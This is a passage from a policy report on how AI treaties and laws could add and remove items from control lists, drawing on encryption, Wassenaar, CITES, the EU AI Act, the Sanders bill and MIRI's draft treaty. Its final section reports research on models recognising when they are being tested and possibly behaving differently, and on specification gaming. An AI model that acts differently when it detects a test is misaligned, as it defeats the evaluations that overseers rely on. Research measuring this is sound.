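Encryption never fully left the list. The government kept the entry and added exceptions until most exporters had little to do beyond a technical review and some reporting.

### What changed the government's mind?

Foreign availability was the most practical argument for decontrol. If buyers can get an equivalent product elsewhere, an export ban costs domestic companies sales without keeping the product from anyone. According to the National Academies report, Congress had already recommended that licensing officials consider this. Officials at first defended the encryption controls by saying only a few countries could make sophisticated products. They later conceded that the number was growing, but still thought the controls could be very effective because most of those countries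 shared American security concerns.

Software companies also complained about the cost of making a weak version for export and a strong one to sell at home. Some buyers wouldn't accept the weak version, and those who did were less safe. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which server software still supported 15 years after the rules had changed.

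The courts added pressure. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that requiring a licence to publish such code violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first, which left the constitutional question unsettled. It could come up again over AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), Ben Vagle writes that it is unclear whether a model's weights, its learned parameters, count as speech, but he wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

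Congress was also considering bills to spread strong encryption. Five House committees approved different, sometimes contradictory versions of one bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced the policy that became the January 2000 rules.

It is hard to say which argument was decisive, because they all supported relaxing the controls. The early exceptions suggest that commerce mattered a great deal. They went first to financial institutions and later to online merchants, who could receive products with keys of any length, with or without key recovery, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. The final policy seems to have satisfied industry, but privacy groups still worried about government surveillance.

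### How the Wassenaar Arrangement changes its lists

The United States also had to deal with its allies' rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use technologies to control. Members discuss technical changes in an expert group and adopt them by consensus at an annual meeting. The lists are politically rather than legally binding, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Each state puts them into effect through its own laws.

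In 1998 Wassenaar's members removed controls on all encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. They also exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and in December 2000 they dropped the 64-bit limit. To qualify, a product had to be on general sale and easy for customers to install without much help from the supplier, and its cryptography had to be hard for them to alter. If a product met the other conditions, a company could release it from most of the controls by putting it on general sale, without a vote by the members.

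Consensus makes other changes slow. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Agreement has been harder still since Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that Russia has used its position to impede updates. The other members can't expel it, because Wassenaar has no formal procedure for doing so and every decision needs consensus.

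The lists can still change despite Russian obstruction, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes as occasional. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) recorded progress on updating its lists. SIPRI found that in 2023 the export control groups with Russia as a member could still make incremental changes but struggled to agree on new categories. This seriously limits a list of emerging technologies, because the most important additions tend to be new categories.

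Some members have responded by adopting similar controls at home, as France did for quantum technology in February 2024. American and European officials have discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). National controls avoid the veto on additions, but they complicate removal, because a company may need each government to drop its own entry and no shared meeting decides when they should.

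### The entry that caught the defenders

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added an entry on "intrusion software", which is designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or control from its owner. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

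The last part caused trouble for security researchers, who look for flaws in software and often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. They send the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Explaining how the attack works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, even though the purpose was to fix the flaw. In 2015, the Commerce Department proposed rules to put the entry into effect. Google objected that they would make the world "less secure", and many of the hundreds of other comments were also critical. The department didn't adopt the rules.

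The United States had agreed to the entry and needed every other member's consent to change it. In December 2017, after two years of negotiation, the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, along with ordinary tools for updating software. The narrower entry stayed on the list, and the United States put its own version into force in 2022.

The correction took four years, even though the mistake was fairly obvious and hurt some of the world's largest companies. An AI list could easily repeat the mistake. Researchers test whether a model can help with a cyberattack by trying to make it do so, so an entry on methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities would cover their work unless the drafters exempted it from the start.

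### Recovered species, cannabis and expiring exemptions

CITES members need the same two-thirds majority to loosen a listing as to tighten it, but their criteria add precautions for loosening. Before a species on Appendix I can leave the appendices, it must spend at least two intervals between conferences (about six years at the present pace) on Appendix II, where members monitor the effects of trade.

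A species that recovers can move quickly to a less strict list without coming off the lists entirely. The American alligator was on Appendix I when the treaty took effect in 1975 and moved to Appendix II in 1979, after its numbers had recovered. It is still there, largely because inspectors could mistake its skin for that of rarer crocodilians. Members can also remain cautious after loosening a listing. In 1997 they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II, but attached conditions that kept most of the ivory trade closed. They have allowed only two rounds of ivory sales since, the last in 2008.

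Cannabis took much longer. The 1961 drug convention put it in Schedule I and also in Schedule IV, which is for drugs that governments consider especially harmful and of little medical value. (Schedule IV is the strictest in the UN system, unlike in the American one.) The World Health Organization's experts didn't fully review cannabis until 2018. They then recommended removing it from Schedule IV because it had medical uses and was less deadly than the other drugs there. Governments put off the vote twice before approving the change in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Cannabis remains in Schedule I, so the vote changed its official medical standing much more than its legal status. Governments adopted none of the experts' five other recommendations on cannabis.

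The Stockholm Convention's members do not appear to have removed any chemical from its lists. But its specific exemptions expire after five years unless the COP extends them, as it did for South Korea's fire-fighting foam. If governments do nothing, exemptions end and bans continue. That makes sense for chemicals that stay in the environment for decades, because new evidence seldom shows that they are harmless.

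### Is removal harder than addition?

Removing an item from a list is often harder than adding one, although the voting rules explain only part of the difference. The UN vote on cannabis needed a simple majority, the same as adding a narcotic. Under a consensus rule, one state can block a removal just as it can block an addition.

A listing can also hamper the research that might justify removing it, as with the untested fentanyls. A minister who loosens a control may be blamed for the next disaster, while few people notice the useful products that a control prevented. This caution can be justified when loosening a control could do permanent harm, such as the extinction of a species, because a mistaken listing can be reversed later.

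Encryption shows that a rich industry with many customers can overcome these obstacles. Cannabis growers and patients had little influence in the UN's drug commission for decades, while software companies had allies in Congress and could point to sales they were losing. AI developers are in a similar position to the software companies, so governments may find it harder to keep a justified entry for leading AI models than to remove an outdated one. Small research groups and users of less profitable models could still be stuck with controls that nobody powerful wants to lift.

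### An AI control that loosened itself

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put AI model weights on the dual-use list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department rule, required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Officials would normally refuse applications, but companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could export without a licence if they met security conditions. Customers anywhere could still use the models over the internet.

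Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau knew of none trained above the threshold and judged that "for now" their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks. The exemption also covered modified copies of a published model, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit.

The rule then used the best open-weight model to set a moving floor for closed ones:

floor = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the number needed to match the best published model

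Suppose, with invented figures, that someone published a model so capable that matching it would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then become free to export, with no proposal, expert review or vote. If open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by nine months, a new closed model would stay under export control for roughly nine months.

The bureau's reasoning resembled the foreign-availability argument over encryption. An adversary would have no reason to steal a closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, which anyone could download. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to judge which open-weight model was the most powerful, and exporters could classify their own models using official guidance.

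The floor was flawed because the bureau explained it by capability, but the legal text counted operations. The bureau observed that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability from the same computation. A closed model could therefore have used fewer operations than the floor and still be more capable than any published model. The bureau acknowledged that better measures might become available and said it would consider them.

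Nobody had to apply the floor, because in May 2025, when most of the rule's duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several allied governments had objected to it, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

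The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and rescinded most of the earlier rule. The new rule controls access to computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The United States dropped its control on weights because a new government disliked the wider rule, not because open-weight models had caught up.

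### Floors, expiry dates and reviews

Governments could build decontrol into an AI list in three main ways, which differ in what happens when nobody acts.

| Design | What loosens the control | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic floor | An outside event, such as the publication of a better open-weight model | The control loosens when the event happens |
| Expiry date, or sunset clause | The passage of time | The control ends |
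| Scheduled review | A new decision | The control continues |

An automatic floor is the fastest way to take a model off the list, which matters when a listed model may be outdated within months. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because a company or government that wants a control removed can publish a model that raises the floor.

Scheduled reviews are safer but can easily become a formality. Under the January 2025 rule, officials also set national quotas on advanced chips for 2025 to 2027 and promised to review later quotas every year. The licensing policy would have continued unless they changed it. Under the Stockholm Convention, governments regularly review whether countries still need DDT to control malaria, and they have kept that use legal since the treaty took effect in 2004. They may well have been right each time, but the reviews haven't set an end date.

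A sunset clause puts more pressure on officials, because they have to justify keeping the control. They can still avoid that pressure, as the repeated extensions of the temporary fentanyl order showed. The main American law on dual-use exports lapsed in 1994, and presidents kept its controls in force by executive order. An expiry date works best if an extension requires new evidence as well as a vote.

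The voting rule matters even more in a treaty. If extending an entry required consensus, any member could end the control by refusing, and Russia could use its veto at Wassenaar to remove entries. An AI treaty with sunset clauses should therefore let a majority extend an entry, perhaps for six months or a year at a time.

### Does wide availability make a capability safe?

A fair objection to an automatic floor is that a dangerous capability doesn't become harmless because many people have it. If a published model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the world would be in more danger, yet closed models of similar strength would automatically come off the list.

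The bureau's narrower claim was that controlling the weaker models would achieve nothing. That is often true of exports, but less often than it seems. The January 2025 rule compared models by their combined results on widely used benchmarks, so a closed model could score below the best open-weight model overall and still be much better at biology or hacking. A floor would be safer if officials compared models on the capability that justified the control.

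Encryption is also a misleading precedent here. Its spread helped criminals and spies but protected far more people, so wide availability was a benefit in itself. Some AI capabilities, such as finding software flaws, may be similar because they also help defenders. Helping someone make a pathogen is different, because defenders can't cancel out the danger simply by having the same model.

Wide availability is a better reason to change the type of control than to drop it. Chlorine is sold worldwide and isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using it as a weapon is illegal. Governments could likewise stop restricting exports of a model that everyone can match, while still requiring its developer to test it, block dangerous requests and report misuse. These duties would do little about copies of open-weight models that people run themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce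 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

That loss of control is the best argument for making some removals slow. Governments can't undo the mistake if they wrongly free a model's weights and the developer publishes them, whereas the harm from controlling a model for six months too long is mostly lost business. CITES's two-step rule would suit this case. A listed model could first move to a lighter category, in which approved researchers and companies could hold the weights under security conditions. Developers could publish the weights only after a period of monitoring.

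## Which AI laws and treaty drafts already contain a list that can grow?

The European Union's AI Act contains several lists that officials can lengthen without a new law, and American export law lets the government add emerging technologies to a control list. No treaty in force has a list like this for AI. The closest is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans.

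| Instrument and list | Who can change it | Who advises | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses | The European Commission | Experts named by member states | The European Parliament or a large majority of governments |
| AI Act, banned practices | Parliament and governments, by a new law | The Commission, after a yearly review | Parliament or governments |
| AI Act, computing threshold for "systemic risk" | The Commission | Experts named by member states | The European Parliament or a large majority of governments |
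| AI Act, individual models with systemic risk | The Commission | A scientific panel | Nobody in advance, though the developer can contest the decision |
| US export law, emerging technologies | The Commerce Department, working with other departments | A technical committee, other agencies and the public | The President, or Congress by a new law |
| MIRI draft, training limits and restricted research | A Director-General for 30 days, then an Executive Council | The agreement's technical staff | The United States or China |

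### The AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on AI systems with "high-risk" uses, which Annex III sorts into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list, so its maker has to manage its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it.

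Under Article 7, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven factors, including any harm the system has already caused and how easily people can reverse its decisions. The 1961 drug convention also relies on comparing candidates with existing entries. Such comparisons are easier than applying an absolute standard, but they make every later decision depend on how strict the first list was.

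The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments sit. Each has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Parliament needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, which is weighted by population. So a single government can't block an addition, and it can't opt out afterwards. As with adjustments under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed beforehand on the subjects the power could cover. The power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

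The European Commission couldn't use Article 7 of the EU AI Act to list one of the most dangerous AI capabilities, helping an amateur make a pathogen, because it falls outside the Act's eight areas. Adding a ninth area would take a new law. The Commission only has to report, by August 2028 and every four years after that, on whether a new area is needed.

### A ban that came through ordinary legislation

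Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures from the internet. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the bans and the high-risk list need changing. For the bans, the Commission can only report its findings, and Parliament and the Council have to pass any amendment.

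In 2026 the EU banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, but the ban had little to do with the AI Act's yearly review. Parliament and the governments added it while negotiating a law that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay and simplify parts of the act. Parliament voted for the package in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, and the Council approved it within two weeks, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, from an EU research project, adds that the new restrictions also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

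Seven months from proposal to approval is fast, and adding a use under Article 7 might not have been much quicker, since the Commission would have had to draft the change and wait for objections. But this case was unusual because the harm was visible and easy to understand, and a bill that had to pass before the summer was already moving through Parliament. A technical danger that only a few specialists recognise would probably have neither advantage.

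The same law postponed duties for high-risk systems, and the act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Adding a use to the high-risk list today would therefore have little effect for some time. The Commission does not appear to have added or removed any uses so far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers delayed the duties without fixing either fault.

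### Listing individual models

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a treaty's listing procedure covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The act presumes that such a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and can argue that its model is an exception. If the model stays on the list, the developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

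The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII sets out seven criteria, covering the model's size, training data, training compute, input and output types, test results, reach among businesses and number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The hypothetical distilled model described earlier used about a fifteenth of the threshold compute, but the Commission could designate it if tests showed that it was as capable as the models above the threshold.

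Article 51 lets the Commission move the threshold through the same procedure as for high-risk uses, and Article 52 lets it amend the Annex XIII criteria. The stated purpose of moving the threshold is to keep up with the state of the art, because better methods and hardware let developers get more from each operation. Keeping up could mean lowering the threshold, since a smaller training run can now produce results that once required a larger one. It could also mean raising the threshold, because the act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, an older model could drop out of the category without becoming any safer. The threshold remains at its original level.

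Under Article 90, a panel of experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel can therefore start a listing, which the Stockholm Convention's review committee and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board can't do. The Commission capped the panel at 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

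An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but if it does, it can demand documents, test the model, and ultimately require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A list that imposes mostly procedural duties can therefore lead to a substantive limit on one model. The designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026, along with the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so its record is too short to judge.

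### The American list of emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. Congress didn't list the technologies. The Commerce Department chooses them with the departments of Defense, State and Energy, drawing on intelligence, public comments and a technical advisory committee that includes people from industry. Commerce must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, whether a control would hold back American research, and whether it would stop the technology from spreading.

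That November the department asked the public about 14 broad fields, including AI and machine learning. Its examples of AI included computer vision, speech recognition and other techniques already in use across the software industry. Companies worried that the government might control whole branches of ordinary research.

The first AI entry was much narrower. In January 2020, the department controlled software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data, but only if it let users do four things: mark examples of an object on screen; adjust those examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation; train the network on them; and use the trained network to find the object in new images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. A program that lacked any one of these features fell outside the entry, the same weakness that underground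 chemists exploit in narrowly worded drug laws.

The entry took effect the day the Commerce Department published it, and comments came afterwards. The department could move that quickly because it used a temporary category whose entries last one year. The rules allow two renewals if the United States has asked its partners to adopt the same control, and further extension only if a senior official finds that national security or foreign policy requires it. Commerce renewed the entry in 2021 and 2022. The 2018 law similarly requires the State Department to propose permanent entries to the relevant international group, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the group has not adopted an entry after three years, officials must decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

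This is a sensible sequence for a fast-moving technology, since one country can act first and then has to make its case to others. In practice, the international groups had agreed first on most of the technologies that Commerce identified in the early years. The satellite entry was a rare unilateral case, for a niche product. When officials later wanted to control the most capable models, they drafted a new entry based on training compute in the short-lived January 2025 rule on model weights.

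### Six traits in a bill before Congress

By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, combines its list with a complete ban from the start.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently outlaw any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

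The bill's list consists of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another is bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more, which are deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

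If the six traits are examples of the general definition, the list could grow without a listing procedure, because prosecutors and courts could decide that a seventh trait "could lead to" superintelligence. This would resemble the US Analogue Act, with similar uncertainty for developers and higher stakes. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties cover reckless conduct as well as deliberate violations. Experts would have a smaller role. Sanders and Casar's early summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes an advisory board that would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice", but Congress would already have chosen the traits.

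The early summary also covered systems that people could "easily" modify to match human abilities. This provision resembles the 1961 drug convention's convertibility rule, and its scope would be just as hard to limit for open-weight models.

The strongest objection to the list is that it would ban systems already in use. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw the leading companies' current products. This seems right on the sponsors' own description of today's models. When they introduced the bill, they said these models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research, which makes it even harder to dismiss automated research as hypothetical.

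Supporters of the bill may intend that. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and hoped that the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. But a list that covers current products on its first day loses the main political advantage of a listing procedure, which is that governments can agree on the method before they know who will lose from it.

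The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Reason points out that the full bill mentions recursive self-improvement, the term for this, only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need new drafting.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In a paper for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a possible treaty. They say they are not experts in international law, that many of their numbers are guesses, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. But the draft's rules for changing limits are more detailed than those in most proposals.

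Article IV sets the limits on training:

- A developer could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or train an existing one further with more than 10²³.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data first and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² operations, nobody would need permission.

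(The draft's commentary describes the middle band as requiring "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article.) The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The lower limit fits with another rule, which would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in monitored buildings. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at full speed 16 of them would reach the limit in about a week:

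10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds ≈ 7.3 days

At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take two years. Someone with a small, unmonitored set of chips could therefore exceed the lower limit with some patience, but exceeding the upper one would take a very long time.

Two further lists cover methods. The agreement's technical body would class restricted research as either banned or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. It would also keep a whitelist of permitted techniques, and any training run in the middle band could use only those. A new training method in that band would be forbidden until somebody approved it, whereas control lists usually work like the Stockholm Convention, which permits a chemical until somebody proves the case against it. Nobody would have to spot a dangerous technique in advance, but harmless new techniques would also have to wait for approval.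 The technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology, and Article IV sets no expiry date for these exceptions.

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, would normally propose changes, and any member of the Executive Council could veto them. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China. When waiting "poses a security risk", the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the maximum size of an unmonitored group of chips, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and any member could veto that approval.

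Thirty days is much shorter than the year or more that a temporary order gives drug regulators. It would leave time for perhaps two rounds of the kind of evaluation METR runs. A developer could postpone a training run until the month was over, so the power would mostly give two governments time to look at the evidence together. That could still be valuable, because the restriction would apply while they talked.

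An emergency change may not last even the 30 days. A separate clause gives each Council member a veto over all decisions by the technical body, and the commentary says that the body's rapid decisions "must survive" that veto. On one reading, the United States or China could cancel an emergency change on its first day. Negotiators would have to settle whether the veto works this way, because a government whose company had caused the emergency would have the strongest reason to use it.

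Either government can free developers from an emergency limit by vetoing its extension, but vetoing an addition to the whitelist keeps that technique forbidden. A whitelist is therefore much less vulnerable to the kind of obstruction that kept chrysotile asbestos off the Rotterdam Convention's list.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version, makes the opposite choice about voting. It was published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book of the same name by two MIRI researchers, and it models its institutions on the OPCW. Its Executive Council has 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The Director-General has the same 30-day power. If the Council can't agree on an emergency change within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. Since ten members are enough to hold a vote, six governments could keep a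 lower training limit in place even if the United States and China both objected. All the treaty's members would meet at least once a year and could revise its annexes on the Council's recommendation.

The majority version would stop any state from protecting its own companies with a single vote, but it would also make it much harder to get the two leading AI powers to join. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond fastest when few governments have to approve a change. Under their version, however, other countries would have to obey limits set by two governments, and could attend the Council's discussions only by invitation and without a vote. Under every treaty in the earlier sections, each member at least gets a vote on new listings or a say through a body it helps elect.

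### A UN panel without a list, and a treaty without one

The United Nations has created an expert body for AI, but the body has no list to maintain. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals. It mainly produces a yearly summary of the research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The first was due for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel covers only non-military AI.

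It has no power to recommend controls, unlike the Stockholm Convention's review committee, which can advise governments to list a particular item. It can report that models have become able to do something dangerous, and governments can draw their own conclusions, as they do with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments could refer to its findings in a future treaty, but they would probably need a separate committee for listing decisions, because a body that recommends bans would find it harder to keep the trust of governments that oppose them.

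Even this modest mandate met resistance. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. That September, President Donald Trump again told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 to countries both inside and outside Europe. It requires its members to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no list of dangerous systems or banned uses, and no procedure for adding one.

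The convention comes closest in Article 16, which asks each member to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with those values. Each government makes that judgement for itself, and the result doesn't bind other members. The convention doesn't cover national defence, lets members exempt their national security work, and mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use. Members must address the risks from private companies, but can choose how.

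The convention has a conference of its members, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. Adding a control list would take an amendment, which enters into force only after every member has accepted it. The Gaborone amendment to CITES took 30 years to enter into force, even though it didn't need every member's acceptance.

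## What should an AI control list name: capabilities, models, training methods or compute?

Governments writing a control list for an AI treaty would have to decide what to list. Existing laws and drafts contain four options. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lists capabilities, the European Commission can designate individual models, MIRI's draft restricts training methods, and both the EU and MIRI set thresholds for training compute.

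A good entry would meet four tests:

- Two inspectors with the same evidence agree on whether the entry applies.
- Somebody can find out that it applies before the harm happens.
- The entry still describes the danger after a few years of technical change.
- Developers can't easily get round it, and it doesn't cover much harmless work.

Parties can agree on what a treaty entry for a single pesticide covers, and that coverage stays the same, because any competent laboratory can identify the substance and the substance never changes. Nothing an AI control list could name is as easy to identify or as stable.

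### Capabilities

An entry that describes a capability comes closest to the harm governments want to prevent. Companies already write such descriptions for their own use. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, for example, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

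Two inspectors could still disagree about that wording, because they would have to decide how much help is significant and whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had reached the threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. A looser entry would cause more disagreement. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill gives unauthorised cyberattacks as an example of a dangerous capability that officials should ensure is removed, but doesn't say how hard a target the system must be able to break into.

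Capability entries should last well. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whatever its size and however its developer trained it, so governments wouldn't have to reword the entry for each new technique. But it is harder to find the capability in time, because a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then the developer has a file of parameters that somebody could steal or publish.

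### How much do the tests miss?

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can read and write while working on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised the usual limits by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks and allowed repeated attempts at each answer. In one version, the models learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Scores depended heavily on these choices, and newer models usually reached higher scores when the token limits were high.

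AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on the number of tokens it may use. It estimates time horizons, as METR does, but for hacking tasks and an 80% chance of success. For the leading models, the time horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a treaty listed models that could reliably do ten-hour hacking tasks, whether these models were on the list would depend on how many tokens the inspector allowed.

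Cost doesn't yet justify the smaller budgets. At its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, running a model five times on each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost:

71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550

Longer tasks will need larger token budgets. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses millions of tokens to do work that takes a human an hour, and billions to do work that takes a week. There is also no obvious point at which to stop raising the budget, because each doubling adds about the same amount to the success rate.

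Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. On a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on a set of hacking tasks, perhaps because it used the extra tokens unproductively.

Tools and prompting also affect test results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the testing group Apollo Research that models often succeed with tools at tasks they fail without them. The paper argues that a capability claim without details of the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

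Capability tests mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test can do it, but one that fails may only have needed more tokens or better tools. A treaty could therefore apply an entry to a model after one confirmed success, and clear a model that failed only if the inspectors had tried hard enough to get it to succeed.

An annex could define "hard enough" by specifying the tools, the number of attempts and a minimum budget. Inspectors would then agree more often, though officials would have to keep raising the minimum. AISI is trying to work out such minimums by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

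### Models that recognise a test

A larger budget won't help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The weakest models scored 0.76 and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

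That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. The evidence on unprompted recognition is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in their visible reasoning, but noted that this is only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, since they may do so without writing it down.

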